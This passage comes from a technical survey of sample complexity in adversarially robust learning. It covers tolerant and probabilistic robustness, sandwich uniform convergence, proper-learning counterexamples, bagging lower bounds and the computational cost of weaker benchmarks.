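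v·d·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε²

examples in the agnostic setting. Write t = εδγ/7. The proof has three parts.

Let OPT(s) be the lowest robust error any member of H achieves on the sample with the sets U^s. As s grows from 0 to γ, OPT(s) never falls and rises by at most 1 in total. OPT(s) may jump at some values of s, but its average rise from s − t to s, over the random distance s, is at most t/(γ − t), which is at most εδ/6. By Markov's inequality, the rise from s − t to s is at most ε/3 with probability at least 1 − δ/2 over the random s.

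To replace U^s(x) with a finite set, let C(x) be the centres of a cover of U^s(x) by balls of radius t/2, with every centre in U^s(x). If h errs at some z within distance s − t of U(x), regularity gives a ball of radius t/2 that contains z and on which h is always wrong. This ball lies inside U^s(x), and its centre is within t/2 of some point of C(x), so h also errs at that point. The robust loss on C therefore lies between the loss at distance s − t and the loss at distance s. Since C(x) has on the order of (D/t)^d points, the finite-set lemma gives uniform convergence for this loss.

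**The chain.** Let h* be the member of H with the lowest robust error on the sets V = U^γ, and let a superscript S mark an error on the sample. Then

R_U(ĥ) ≤ R_C(ĥ) ≤ R_C^S(ĥ) + ε/3 ≤ OPT(s) + ε/3 ≤ OPT(s − t) + 2ε/3

and

OPT(s − t) ≤ R_C^S(h*) ≤ R_C(h*) + ε/3 ≤ R_V(h*) + ε/3.

Together these give R_U(ĥ) ≤ R_V(H) + ε.

Bounded linear classifiers are regular, so TolRERM learns them from about d²·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε² examples, even for the perturbation sets that defeat every proper learner without tolerance. The example with three arcs shows how this can happen. A tolerance of 0.06 extends each arc slightly into its neighbours, so the +1 side of a classifier no longer fits inside a single arc. Every member then fails on at least two of the three inputs, and the benchmark rises from 0 to 1/2. Any classifier that fails on only one input without tolerance now meets this easier benchmark, even though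 the classifier itself has not improved.

For classes that are not regular, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the same bound with v replaced by the largest VC dimension of the robust loss class at any single ball radius. This dimension is infinite for the class built from prime powers, so that class has no such bound.

### Why plain RERM is enough

Raman and colleagues isolate the principle behind these proofs and call it sandwich uniform convergence. Suppose three losses satisfy

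ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ 1

for every member of H and every example, and that uniform convergence holds for the middle loss ℓ. Then the member of H with the lowest ℓ₂ on the sample has an ℓ₁ error at most ε above the lowest ℓ₂ error in H. This takes as many examples as ℓ needs for accuracy ε/2, plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε².

The proof follows the same chain of inequalities as the agnostic bound for RERM-and-smooth, with ℓ as the intermediate loss. It uses uniform convergence only once, for the learner's output ĥ.

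In tolerant learning, ℓ₁ is the robust loss on U and ℓ₂ is the robust loss on V. The middle loss has to exist, but the learner never computes it. RERM-and-smooth has to smooth its output for the left inequality to hold, but with regular classes the inequality already holds for the unsmoothed ĥ.

The lemma also makes TolRERM's random distance unnecessary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare ĥ with h* through the finite set, so they need OPT to be nearly flat around s. The sandwich argument compares ĥ with h* directly on V, so a finite set with spacing of order γ is fine enough if the class is regular at that scale. The logarithm then no longer depends on ε or δ. For d = 10, balls of radius r, a tolerance of 0.1r and ε = δ = 0.05, the factor on v falls from 113 to about 38, ignoring constants. The learner is plain RERM with the larger perturbation sets.

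Raman and colleagues state their version for "nice" perturbation sets. For every member h and every point z in U(x), some ball of radius a must contain z, lie inside V(x) and have a single label under h. Their example is linear classifiers through the origin, with test radius r and benchmark radius 3r. For a point z in the test ball, the required ball has radius r and a centre shifted from z away from the decision boundary. At most 7^d balls of radius r are needed to cover a ball of radius 3r, so log k is at most about 2d and the bound is of order d²/ε². They describe this as close to the ordinary sample size, but it is larger by a factor of d. RERM also learns this class without any tolerance, so the example illustrates the condition but doesn't show a benefit from tolerance.

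The lemma also explains why tolerance cannot help with the class of prime powers. Each member has the same robust loss at both radii on every centre, so any loss between the two must equal both. This loss class has unbounded dimension on the centres, and uniform convergence fails.

### Do the counterexamples matter in practice?

Much of the evidence suggests that the impossibility results for proper learning matter little in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the perturbation sets in the non-tolerant result "combinatorial in nature" and unlikely to match any practical threat. The tolerant theorem uses ordinary balls, but its classifiers have infinitely many isolated errors, which no network of fixed size can have.

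The impossibility disappears for a fixed ReLU architecture and Euclidean balls. The statement "some point within r of x gets the wrong label" is a formula about the weights and the input that uses only polynomial inequalities and "there exists". Alfred Tarski proved that such a formula can be rewritten without "there exists", and a class defined by a fixed number of polynomial inequalities has finite VC dimension. The robust loss class therefore has finite VC dimension, and RERM succeeds with enough data. But the dimension may be far too large for any real dataset.

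Leaving the class may also be only a small drawback when H is a set of networks, since a vote of several networks is itself a wider network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be a form of overparameterization, the use of more parameters than the data seem to require, but they don't prove the two are equivalent.

The counterexamples show that VC dimension alone cannot guarantee that adversarial training generalizes, even with tolerance and perturbation sets that are balls, so any guarantee has to use some further property of the class, the perturbation sets or the training method. Raman and colleagues consider proper learning important because practitioners fit a single network by gradient descent and because proper algorithms are often simpler to implement.

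In the theorems' counterexamples, a classifier is robust on every training example but fails on new ones. A similar failure occurs in practice. In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that continued adversarial training kept lowering the robust loss on training images while robust accuracy on new images got worse. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite this robust overfitting as a sign that robust learning needs new theory.

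The resemblance does not establish a common cause. Robust learning can need many more examples even where RERM eventually works, as in the Gaussian mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, and a network trained on too little data would show the same gap. Networks also seem to share errors, since Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that an altered image that fools one network often fools another trained on different data. In the 2019 class and the class of prime powers, by contrast, a vote removes the errors because no two members that fail on the same training problem err at the same point. Where networks share errors, a vote removes fewer of them, and removing the rest takes more data or a different training method.

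## When a learner judged on random perturbations can stay inside the class

When the perturbation sets are ordinary balls, proper learners fail at worst-case robust learning on some classes because classifiers in those classes mislabel isolated points. The ρ-probabilistic loss counts an error only when a classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations. Under uniform noise, isolated points don't add to this loss, so a proper learner for these classes can return any classifier in the class.

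However, Raman and colleagues proved that the ρ-loss does not make proper learning possible in general. For every ρ in [0, 1), they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the ρ-loss, even with unlimited data. In their construction, the noise is uniform over ordinary balls, and some member of the class has loss 0 on the whole distribution.

### Using up the allowance

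The construction again starts from n centres with disjoint balls and defines one classifier h_B for each subset B of the centres. Private regions, which are small sets with positive volume, replace the private points of the 2019 class. Each ball also contains a shared region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of it. h_B labels every shared region −1, along with its own private regions, one in the ball of each centre in B. It labels everything else +1, including the centres.

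If a centre with label +1 is not in B, then h_B mislabels only the shared region, so the failing share is exactly ρ and the loss is 0. If the centre is in B, h_B also mislabels the private region, which pushes the share just above ρ, so the loss is 1. Since every subset B occurs, the loss class shatters all n centres. The class itself still has VC dimension 1, because all its members agree on the shared regions and the private regions behave like the private points in the 2019 construction.

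Each centre belongs to 2^(n−1) subsets, so its ball must hold that many private regions. Raman and colleagues give each region at most a fraction (1 − ρ)/2^n of the ball, so together they fill at most half of the space outside the shared region. For ρ = 0.1 and n = 30, a ball holds about 537 million private regions, each smaller than a billionth of the ball. A member then passes at a centre where it errs on 10% of the perturbations and fails at one where it errs on 10.00000008%.

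The rest of the proof is the 2019 counting argument, which again shows that the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. To get a single class that works for every sample size, members built for one group of centres must fail on the centres of all other groups. In 2019 this took only one wrong point per ball, but here a member has to mislabel more than a fraction ρ of each of those balls. Raman and colleagues therefore reserve one more region in every ball, which only members from other groups label −1.

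This is compatible with the theorem of Robey and colleagues, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that the ρ-loss can reduce the number of examples needed for learning. In their class, all of a member's errors in a ball fit within the allowance ρ. Here, errors common to all members already use up the allowance, so any further error incurs loss.

The class works only for the ρ it was built for. In the example with 30 centres, every member has loss 0 on every centre if the cutoff rises from 0.1 to 0.1001, and loss 1 on every centre if it falls to 0.0999. Either way, a learner can return any member.

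### Losses without a jump

Proper learning becomes possible again if the loss changes gradually with the failing share s. For a classifier h and an example (x, y), let t be the average of y·h(z) over the random perturbations z of x. This average vote equals 1 − 2s, so it runs from 1, when h is right on all perturbations, down to −1. Raman and colleagues consider losses of the form ℓ(t), where ℓ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in t changes the loss by at most L times as much. They prove that minimizing the average of such a loss over the sample learns every class of VC dimension v, for every noise distribution, from about

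(v·L²·ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples. The table lists some members of this family.

| Loss | As a function of s | Lipschitz constant L |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | s | 1/2 |
| Hinge | 2s | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(2s − 1) | 2.7 |
| Squared | 4s² | 4 |
| Truncated at ρ | min(s/ρ, 1) | 1/(2ρ), or 5 for ρ = 0.1 |
| ρ-probabilistic | 1 if s > ρ, otherwise 0 | none |

Average-case robustness is the easiest of these, because a learner can simply run ERM on one randomly altered copy of each example.

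The truncated loss is the 0–1 version of the tail average that Robey and colleagues minimize during training. So a proper learner can get close to the lowest tail average in H, but it may not be able to get close to the lowest ρ-loss, which the tail average was meant to replace.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Each of the m examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1. The complexity is the highest correlation between the signs and the values of any function in the set, averaged over all choices of signs. When it is small, uniform convergence holds.

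By a theorem of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, known as the contraction principle, applying an L-Lipschitz function to every function in a set multiplies the complexity by at most L. It is therefore enough to bound the complexity of the average votes. The label y_i can be merged into the random sign σ_i, since the product is again a random sign. Drawing a perturbation z_i of each input x_i, we have

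max over h of E[Σ σ_i·h(z_i)] ≤ E[max over h of Σ σ_i·h(z_i)],

where E averages over the perturbations. The inequality holds because choosing the best h separately for each draw can only do better than using one h for all of them. For any fixed draw, the right side involves only H on m points, and standard VC theory bounds its complexity by order √(v·ln(m/v)/m). Multiplying by L and setting the result equal to ε gives the sample size. A sharper VC bound, without the logarithm, reduces it to (v·L² + ln(1/δ))/ε².

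The worst-case loss does not allow this exchange because the adversary picks z after seeing h, whereas random perturbations do not depend on h. The ρ-loss also uses random perturbations, but it jumps at s = ρ, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L and the contraction principle does not apply.

Raman and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution for every input and leave input-dependent noise to future work. Their positive result does not need this assumption, because the argument still holds if each z_i comes from its own distribution.

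The function of s need not be Lipschitz either. Rice and colleagues' norm of the 0–1 loss, s^(1/q), has infinite slope at s = 0 when q is above 1. But replacing every s below ε^q with ε^q changes the norm by at most ε and gives a function with a finite slope. The resulting bound on the number of examples is of order v/ε^(2q), up to logarithms, which is of order 10^20 at q = 10 and ε = 0.1. The same method works for any continuous function of s, although the number of examples may be enormous.

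Noise can also make a class easier to learn. Raman and colleagues consider the classifiers that label x with the sign of sin(ωx), one for each real number ω, which form a class of infinite VC dimension. Their perturbations multiply x by a random number between −1 and 1. Since sine is an odd function, every classifier with ω ≠ 0 labels the perturbed copies of any x ≠ 0 as +1 and −1 equally often. After averaging, only two functions remain, and the class is learnable under every Lipschitz loss.

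### Comparing at a stricter level

A learner can also keep the ρ-loss, which lets it fail on a fraction ρ of the perturbations, and accept a weaker benchmark, the best member of H at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. Raman and colleagues prove that it can then stay inside H by choosing the member with the lowest ρ*-loss on the sample.

The proof uses sandwich uniform convergence, the principle that explains why plain RERM succeeds in tolerant learning. The middle loss here is a ramp:

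0 if s ≤ ρ*,
(s − ρ*)/(ρ − ρ*) if s lies between ρ* and ρ, and
1 if s ≥ ρ.

If s is above ρ, the ramp is 1, so the ramp is never below the ρ-loss. It is positive only when s is above ρ*, so it is never above the ρ*-loss. Its slope is finite, so uniform convergence holds for it, and the number of examples is about

(v/(ρ − ρ*)² · ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)·ε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For ρ = 0.1 and ρ* = 0.05, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 400. With v = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 6, and the formula gives 9.6 million examples, compared with 5,200 for ordinary agnostic learning. Both figures leave out constants.

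This is also a form of tolerance, applied to the fraction of failures instead of the radius. In the counterexample class with ρ = 0.1, the shared regions make every member fail on at least 10% of every ball. At ρ* = 0.05, every member therefore has loss 1 on every positive centre. The benchmark does too, so any learner can match it. Tolerance in the radius helped the bounded linear classifiers in the same way, by raising the benchmark's loss.

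### Finitely many perturbations

Proper learning under the ρ-loss is also possible without a weaker benchmark if each U(x) contains at most K points, whatever their probabilities. The bound for RERM with finite perturbation sets carries over, because the ρ-loss of h, like its worst-case loss, depends only on the labels that h gives to those points. Minimizing the ρ-loss on the sample therefore takes about

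(v·ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples. Strictly speaking, digital images always fall under this result. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, there are at most 17^3,072 perturbations, and ln K is about 8,700. Learning is then possible in principle, but the bound is far too large to be of use.

The finite case is more useful as a tool for the comparison between ρ and ρ*. About

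K = 4v/(ρ − ρ*)²

random points of U(x) are enough to estimate the failing share of every member of H at once, to within (ρ − ρ*)/2 and up to a constant factor in K. Fix such a set of points for each x. Let the middle loss be 1 if h mislabels more than a fraction (ρ + ρ*)/2 of them, and 0 otherwise. If s is above ρ, the estimate is above (ρ + ρ*)/2, and if the estimate is above (ρ + ρ*)/2, then s is above ρ*. The new loss therefore lies between the ρ-loss and the ρ*-loss, just as the ramp does. It depends on only K points for each input, so the bound for finite sets applies.

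Only the bound changes, and the learner never has to find these points. The table compares the two versions for ρ = 0.1, v = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, again without constants.

| Benchmark level ρ* | Examples, by the ramp | Examples, by finite sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.6 million | 40,000 |
| 0.09 | 304 million | 53,000 |
| 0.099 | 40 billion | 71,000 |

With finite sets, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/(ρ − ρ*). A proper learner cannot avoid some growth of this kind. If the shared regions fill a fraction ρ* of each ball and each private region fills slightly more than ρ − ρ*, then on the order of 1/(ρ − ρ*) private regions fit into a ball, which is enough for the counterexample to work with about log₂(1/(ρ − ρ*)) centres. As ρ* approaches ρ, the number of centres grows without limit, and at ρ* = ρ proper learning becomes impossible.

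### Training against the worst case

Setting ρ* = 0 leaves a benchmark very close to the worst-case one. Raman and colleagues go all the way and compare the learner's ρ-loss with the lowest worst-case error in H. They show that RERM, which fails in general when the test is also worst-case, meets this guarantee with about

(v/ρ² · ln(1/(ρε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples. They point out that RERM does not use the noise distribution, so the guarantee holds for any distribution. That distribution must not depend on the training result, however. If someone could choose the noise after seeing the classifier, all of it could fall on the classifier's errors, and the test would be worst-case again.

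They also read the bound in the other direction: for a fixed sample, it gives the smallest ρ for which the learner has a guarantee. By their formula, halving ρ takes about four times as many examples. The η-nets from the analysis of RERM-and-smooth give a much better rate. A set of about (v/ρ)·ln(1/ρ) points in U(x) is enough to include an error of every member of H that fails on more than a fraction ρ of U(x). The loss on these points lies between the ρ-loss and the worst-case loss, so RERM needs only about

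(v·ln(v/ρ) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples, up to smaller terms. With the same v, ε and δ as before, this is about 23,000 examples at ρ = 0.1 and 76,000 at ρ = 10⁻⁶, whereas the formula with 1/ρ² gives 2.1 million and about 7 × 10^16.

These bounds imply that, with enough data, RERM's excess worst-case error comes almost entirely from inputs on which it mislabels only a tiny share of the perturbations.

### An adversary that chooses the noise

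The losses so far use one noise distribution for each input. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, let an adversary choose among k distributions. The loss on an example is the expected error under the worst of them:

max over u in U(x) of P[h(z) ≠ y], with z drawn from u.

With k = 1, this is the average-case loss. If each distribution puts all its weight on a single point, it is the worst-case loss over k points.

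Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is enough for proper learning under this loss. Their learner draws about M = ln(1/ε)/ε² random perturbations from each distribution for every training example and picks the member of H with the lowest loss on them. In the agnostic setting it needs about

(v·ln(Mk/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

training examples. For ε = 0.05 and k = 10, M is about 1,200 and the logarithm about 12. The maximum does no harm here because it is taken over averages, and if each average changes by a small amount, their maximum changes by no more than that.

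They extend the result to infinitely many distributions, provided that each is close to one of k representatives. Their motivating case is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input before classifying it. If an adversary moves x by half the noise's standard deviation, the distributions of the noisy input before and after the move differ by about 0.2 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The expected error therefore rises by at most 0.2, whichever direction the adversary chose.

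### Why the cutoff matters less in practice

All the positive results avoid the sharp cutoff by replacing it with a continuous loss, leaving a gap between the test level and the benchmark level, or limiting the number of perturbations. The negative theorem depends on telling apart classifiers when the shares of perturbations they fail on differ by less than a billionth. A tester would need to sample about 10^17 random perturbations of each input to detect such a difference.

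Suppose a tester instead draws 100 random perturbations of each input and records an error if the classifier mislabels more than 10 of them. Classifiers that fail on 5%, 10% and 20% of each input's perturbations then get errors on about 1%, 42% and 99% of inputs, respectively. The expected result is a smooth function of the failure rate s with slope at most about 13, so the theorem on Lipschitz losses applies. The finite case gives a better bound, since each test depends on the labels of only 100 points. If the learner minimizes the same count on its training examples, using 100 random perturbations of each, it can stay inside H and needs about v·ln 100/ε² examples. The difficulty arises only for the exact ρ-loss, which nobody can measure by sampling.

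Even with the exact loss, a learner can stay inside many familiar classes. For linear classifiers with uniform noise in a Euclidean ball and ρ below 1/2, the ρ-loss equals the worst-case loss at a smaller radius, so RERM at that radius learns from about d/ε² examples. For a ReLU network of fixed size whose inputs can change by up to a fixed amount in each coordinate, the mislabelled perturbations form a finite number of polytopes. Their total volume is a piecewise rational function of the weights and the input, so a fixed number of polynomial inequalities can express the condition s > ρ. As with the worst-case loss, the loss class then has a finite, though possibly very large, VC dimension.

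### Leaving the class

It appears to be open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under the ρ-loss when the learner may output any classifier. The May 2023 version of the paper by Raman and colleagues defines learning under the ρ-loss in this general form, but its theorems cover only proper learners. The published version lists characterizing the properly learnable classes as an open problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri and Montasser study only the worst-case loss, and a learner that matches the lowest worst-case error in H may not match the lowest ρ-loss in H.

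The counterexample leaves the question open, because a majority vote of any three different members built for the same group of centres gives −1 only to the shared regions within that group's balls. The vote errs on exactly a fraction ρ of each ball, so it has loss 0 on every centre.

In general, though, voting can make the ρ-loss worse. For example, if three disjoint regions each fill 5% of a ball and three classifiers each mislabel a different pair of them, every classifier fails on 10% of the ball, but their majority vote fails on all three regions, or 15%. At ρ = 0.1, each classifier has loss 0 and the vote has loss 1. A vote can at most double the average failing share of its members, because at least half of them must err wherever the vote does. The resulting guarantee at level 2ρ is of little use because a proper learner can already reach any level above ρ.

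The proof for binomial bagging has the same difficulty. It fixes one misclassified point for each mistake of the vote, and it requires every classifier trained on an example to be correct at that example's point. At ρ = 0, such a point still exists in the realizable setting. Each classifier trained on the example errs on a set of probability zero, and the union of these finitely many sets also has probability zero. The vote errs on a set of positive probability, so that set contains a point that all of those classifiers label correctly. The rest of the proof then works, with the same limit of 60v mistakes.

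For ρ above 0, each classifier trained on the example may err on a fraction ρ of the ball. Different classifiers can err in different places, so there may be no point that all of them label correctly. The boosting method that Montasser and colleagues used in 2019 has a related problem. It trains on every altered version of an example with the original label, but under the ρ-loss even the best member of H may mislabel some of these versions, and the learner has no information about which ones.

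## How much computation a weaker benchmark saves

Bagging reaches the best possible sample size with the original benchmark, but it needs many training runs. Montasser's learner calls RERM on the order of v* + log(1/δ) times in the realizable setting and about v*·log(m/δ) times in the agnostic setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri draw a separate random selection of subsets for each of about 3m/4 initial segments of the sample, so their learner makes on the order of m·(v* + log(m/δ)) calls. For a neural network, each call is a complete adversarial training run, and a tolerant learner needs only one.

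### Why fewer than v* runs can fail

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERM runs is enough for an optimal learner. Montasser proved that no such small number works in general for robust learning. Take any VC dimension v, any sample size m, and any learner that knows the class only through RERM and calls it at most v* − 1 times, where v* = 2^(v+1) − 1. Then there is a class with VC dimension v and dual VC dimension v*, and a distribution, on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds even when the problem is realizable and the learner may combine the classifiers it receives in any way. At v = 10, 2,046 calls can therefore be too few, and at v = 20, two million can be too few.

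In the construction, each point has a correct label and a list of at most B = 2^v − 1 classifiers, the only ones in H that get it wrong. Each example with label y has its own random set A, which contains nearly every classifier, and U(x) is the set of all points with correct label y whose lists include only members of A. A classifier has robust loss 1 exactly when it belongs to A. One classifier, the target, never belongs to A and so has zero robust error. Every other member of H fails on more than 99.9% of examples. But H is so large that, after m examples, about 1,000·v* of these members still have no robust error on the sample. RERM may return any of them, and v* − 1 calls to it return the target with probability below 0.001.

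Once the learner has v* = 2B + 1 different classifiers, their majority vote is correct everywhere, because at most B of them err at any point. With only 2B classifiers a tie is possible, and no rule that uses only their predictions can always break it correctly. For example, let v = 1, so that B = 1 and v* = 3, and suppose that RERM returns f₁ and f₂. Suppose also that only f₁ errs at a point P, where the correct label is +1, and only f₂ errs at a point Q, where the correct label is −1. At both points f₁ predicts −1 and f₂ predicts +1, so any such rule gives the same answer at P and Q and errs at one of them.

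| | At P | At Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +1 | −1 |
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Every other classifier | +1 | −1 |

Each returned classifier gives P and Q the same label, so the learner cannot tell them apart. To keep it from recognizing them by their position, Montasser fills the input space with many shuffled copies of the whole set of points. A test example almost always comes from a copy that the training sample missed. The learner could infer something about the shuffling from which classifier RERM returns, but very little per copy because there are so many. The learner's expected robust error is above 0.49.

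The class H in the theorem depends on the sample size m and has about (1,000·v*)^(m+1) members. For a finite class of N members, one RERM call is enough once the sample exceeds about ln N/ε, which for H at v = 10 is 14.5·(m + 1)/ε examples. More data can therefore replace the extra calls for any one of these classes, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

Many familiar classes have a much smaller v*. For linear classifiers, v* is about the same as v, so bagging needs on the order of ten runs in ten dimensions. For networks of threshold units, v* is at most a polynomial in v. This bound is still large for large networks, whose VC dimension can be in the millions, but nobody has shown that they need that many runs.

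### One classifier at many points

The 2025 tolerant learners of Ashtiani and colleagues, which run RERM once, avoid the lower bound because they can use information about which points must share a label. Montasser's construction provides no such information, since every subset of a copy is the perturbation set of some input. With balls and tolerance, the ball of radius γr around a test point z lies inside V(x), whichever input x the adversary started from. A classifier that is robust on V(x) must therefore give every point in that small ball the same label. This lets the learner evaluate one classifier at many points near z, instead of evaluating many classifiers at z as bagging does.

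Tolerance also limits how many perturbed points the learner has to consider. The lower bound needs perturbation sets whose size k grows with the sample size m, so that log k exceeds m. With tolerance, RERM-and-discretize replaces each ball with grid points whose number does not grow with m, so the construction would fit this setting only if d grew with m.

The saving in total training work depends on v*. Suppose the work in a run is proportional to its number of examples, and take d = 10, γ = 0.1, v = 10 and v* = 2,047. Bagging's runs use 5/8 of the sample on average, so together they process about 1,280 times the basic sample of order v/ε. RERM-and-smooth needs about 26 times the basic sample but processes it only once, so it does about 1/50 of the work, ignoring constants. For linear classifiers in ten dimensions, bagging's ten or so runs process only about 6 times the basic sample, which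 is less work than RERM-and-smooth does.

Perturb-and-smooth uses ordinary training, so it doesn't need even a single RERM run, but the number of examples it requires limits it to very low dimensions. At d = 2 and γ = 1, it needs about 12 times as many examples as an ordinary learner.

### The cost of each prediction

A bagged vote must evaluate all its members on every input, whereas a smoothed classifier evaluates one member of H at randomly chosen neighbours of the input. As in the earlier case, 250 neighbours keep the chance of a wrong vote below one in a million for RERM-and-smooth, because a classifier that is correct on the whole net in V(x) errs on less than a third of the small ball around z. This number does not depend on v, d or γ.

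The table uses v = 10, v* = 2,047, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, and leaves out the constants in the number of runs and examples.

| Learner | Training runs | Factor on v in the sample size | Classifiers to store | Evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, no tolerance | 2,047 of RERM | 1 | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| RERM-and-smooth | 1 of RERM | 26 | 1 | 250 |
| RERM-and-discretize | 1 of RERM | 35 | 1 | 1 |
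| Perturb-and-smooth | 1 of ERM | 26 billion | 1 | 250 |

The sampled vote is random, so an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly gets a new chance of a wrong answer each time. Doubling the number of sampled neighbours to 500 brings the failure probability below one in a trillion. Linear classifiers need no sampling, because smoothing leaves them unchanged.

### When the learner can only sample perturbations

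Perturb-and-smooth learns about each perturbation set only from random points in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that when the sets can have any shape, a tolerant learner may need on the order of (D/γ)^d random draws if the sets have diameter D > 10γ, where γ is again an absolute distance.

The proof uses a class of two linear classifiers, h₁ and h₂, with parallel boundaries. The data consist of one positive and one negative input, each with probability 1/2. The learner knows this distribution, so training examples give it no new information. In one version, each perturbation set is a large ball on its own side of the boundary of h₁, so h₁ has robust error 0. In the other, each set also includes a small ball of radius 2.5γ that crosses this boundary, so h₁ fails on both inputs, while h₂ labels both −1 and fails only on the positive one. The learner has to find out whether the small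 balls are there. For D = 100γ and d = 10, even after the sets grow by γ on all sides, a small ball takes up less than one part in 10^11 of its set's volume. A single call to RERM on the enlarged sets distinguishes the two versions, because it returns h₁ in the first and h₂ in the second.

Tolerance saves computation only if the perturbation sets have a known, simple shape or the learner has some way to search them. Counting calls to a robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) oracle leaves out the computation that this search takes.

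### Benchmarks with slack in other problems

RERM can be slow even for linear classifiers and balls. When some labels are wrong, finding a linear classifier close to the lowest robust error is computationally intractable, for perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm or by the largest change in any coordinate (the L∞ norm). Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, made it tractable for a fixed radius r by relaxing the guarantee in two ways. The inputs lie in the unit ball, the learner outputs a linear classifier, and its robust error at radius (1 − ν)r must be at most (1 + a) times the lowest robust error at radius r, plus ε. A slack of ν = 0.1 corresponds to a tolerance of 1/9. For the Euclidean norm, the algorithm needs about 1/(ε²ν²r²) examples and time

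(1/a)^O(1/(ν²r²)) · poly(d/ε),

where poly stands for some polynomial. It starts from an online learner that makes at most M mistakes, with M of order 1/(ν²r²), on examples that some linear classifier gets right at radius r. It repeatedly feeds this learner a random example that the current classifier gets wrong. While the current error is too high, at least a share a/2 of those examples are ones that the best classifier gets right. A run that picks only such examples cannot last beyond M mistakes, so it ends with a good classifier, and the algorithm repeats the process until one run succeeds. The time is polynomial in d, but at r = ν = 0.1 the exponent is of order 10,000, so the result concerns growth rates more than practice. For L∞ perturbations and constant ν and a, the time is d^O(1/r²)·poly(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that proper learners cannot do much better when ν is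 small, assuming that no subexponential algorithm can approximately solve the satisfiability problem 3SAT. An earlier paper on the Euclidean case, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), left the exact cost for improper learners as an open problem.

Slack can also speed up learning without an adversary. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, ask the learner to come within ε of the lowest value in H of

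P[f(x + σz) ≠ y], with z a standard Gaussian,

while the learner's own error counts only on the unaltered x. For a linear classifier, an input on the correct side of the boundary adds 0.5 to the benchmark if it lies on the boundary, 0.16 at distance σ and 0.001 at distance 3σ. A classifier therefore gains little by fitting its boundary exactly between inputs, which is how hardness proofs encode difficult problems. The result covers classifiers that depend on only k unknown directions and whose boundaries have Gaussian surface area at most Γ, meaning their area weighted by the Gaussian density. For inputs in the unit ball, the algorithm needs k^poly(Γ/(σε)) examples and time polynomial in that number and d. It works by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the labels, since averaging over the noise makes such an approximation possible. With σ of order r/√(k·log(1/ε)), the Gaussian benchmark is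 at most ε above the lowest worst-case robust error at radius r, so the same algorithm competes with the best robust classifier. For intersections of k linear classifiers, this reduces the best earlier running time from k^poly(k/(rε)) to k^poly(log k/(rε)), apart from factors polynomial in d. The output itself has no robustness guarantee.

In online learning, the weaker benchmark saves mistakes, not running time. On thresholds over the interval from 0 to 1, an adversary can force endless mistakes by always placing the next input in the middle of the gap between the known negative and positive inputs and choosing the label the learner did not predict. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* compares the learner, judged on the inputs as they arrive, with the best member of H judged on balls of radius r around them. At r = 0.01, five halvings shrink the gap from 1 to 0.031, and after a sixth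 it is below 2r, so the benchmark must err too. In general, over T rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the benchmark by at most

√(T·v·log(e·C/v)),

where C is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the input space. For thresholds with r = 0.01 and T = 10,000, C is 50 and the excess is at most about 220 mistakes. For the unit ball in d dimensions, the bound is of order √(T·v·d·log(1 + 2/r)). Every metric space has a class for which the general bound is tight, so the dependence on d cannot disappear in general, whereas bagging removes it when the examples come from a fixed distribution.

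## How much protection each weaker guarantee gives up

A tolerant learner is still evaluated against an adversary at radius r, but its guarantee is weak whenever the lowest error in H at the larger radius is high. Probabilistic robustness gives up more protection because it replaces the adversary with randomly drawn perturbations.

### When the tolerant benchmark is too easy

The two-point example that Ashtiani and colleagues use against perturb-and-smooth, with inputs at −1 and 1, is also the extreme case for the benchmark. The best threshold has robust error 0 at radius 1 but 1/2 at any larger radius. Labeling everything +1 also gives robust error 1/2, so a learner can meet the tolerant guarantee without using its data, however small γ is, even though a perfect classifier exists at radius 1.

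The jump happens at r only because the intervals around the two inputs touch exactly. In general, two inputs with different labels a distance D apart do no harm as long as γ is below D/(2r) − 1.

For other distributions, let h* be the member of H with the lowest robust error at radius r. The benchmark can exceed that error by at most the probability that h* is robust on U(x) but errs somewhere in V(x) outside U(x). In the Gaussian model from the discussion of the probabilistic loss, with the class means at distance 2 from the origin and r = 1, the lowest robust error of a linear classifier is 15.9% at radius 1, 18.4% at radius 1.1 and 50% at radius 2. A tolerance of γ = 0.1 therefore raises the benchmark by 2.5 percentage points, while γ = 1 raises it to 50% and makes the guarantee worthless.

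Where the error rises smoothly like this, a smaller γ removes most of the loss with a modest increase in the sample bounds. Reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the gap in the Gaussian model to about 0.02 points. In ten dimensions, it raises the term d·log(1 + 1/γ) in the tolerant sample bounds from 24 to 69.

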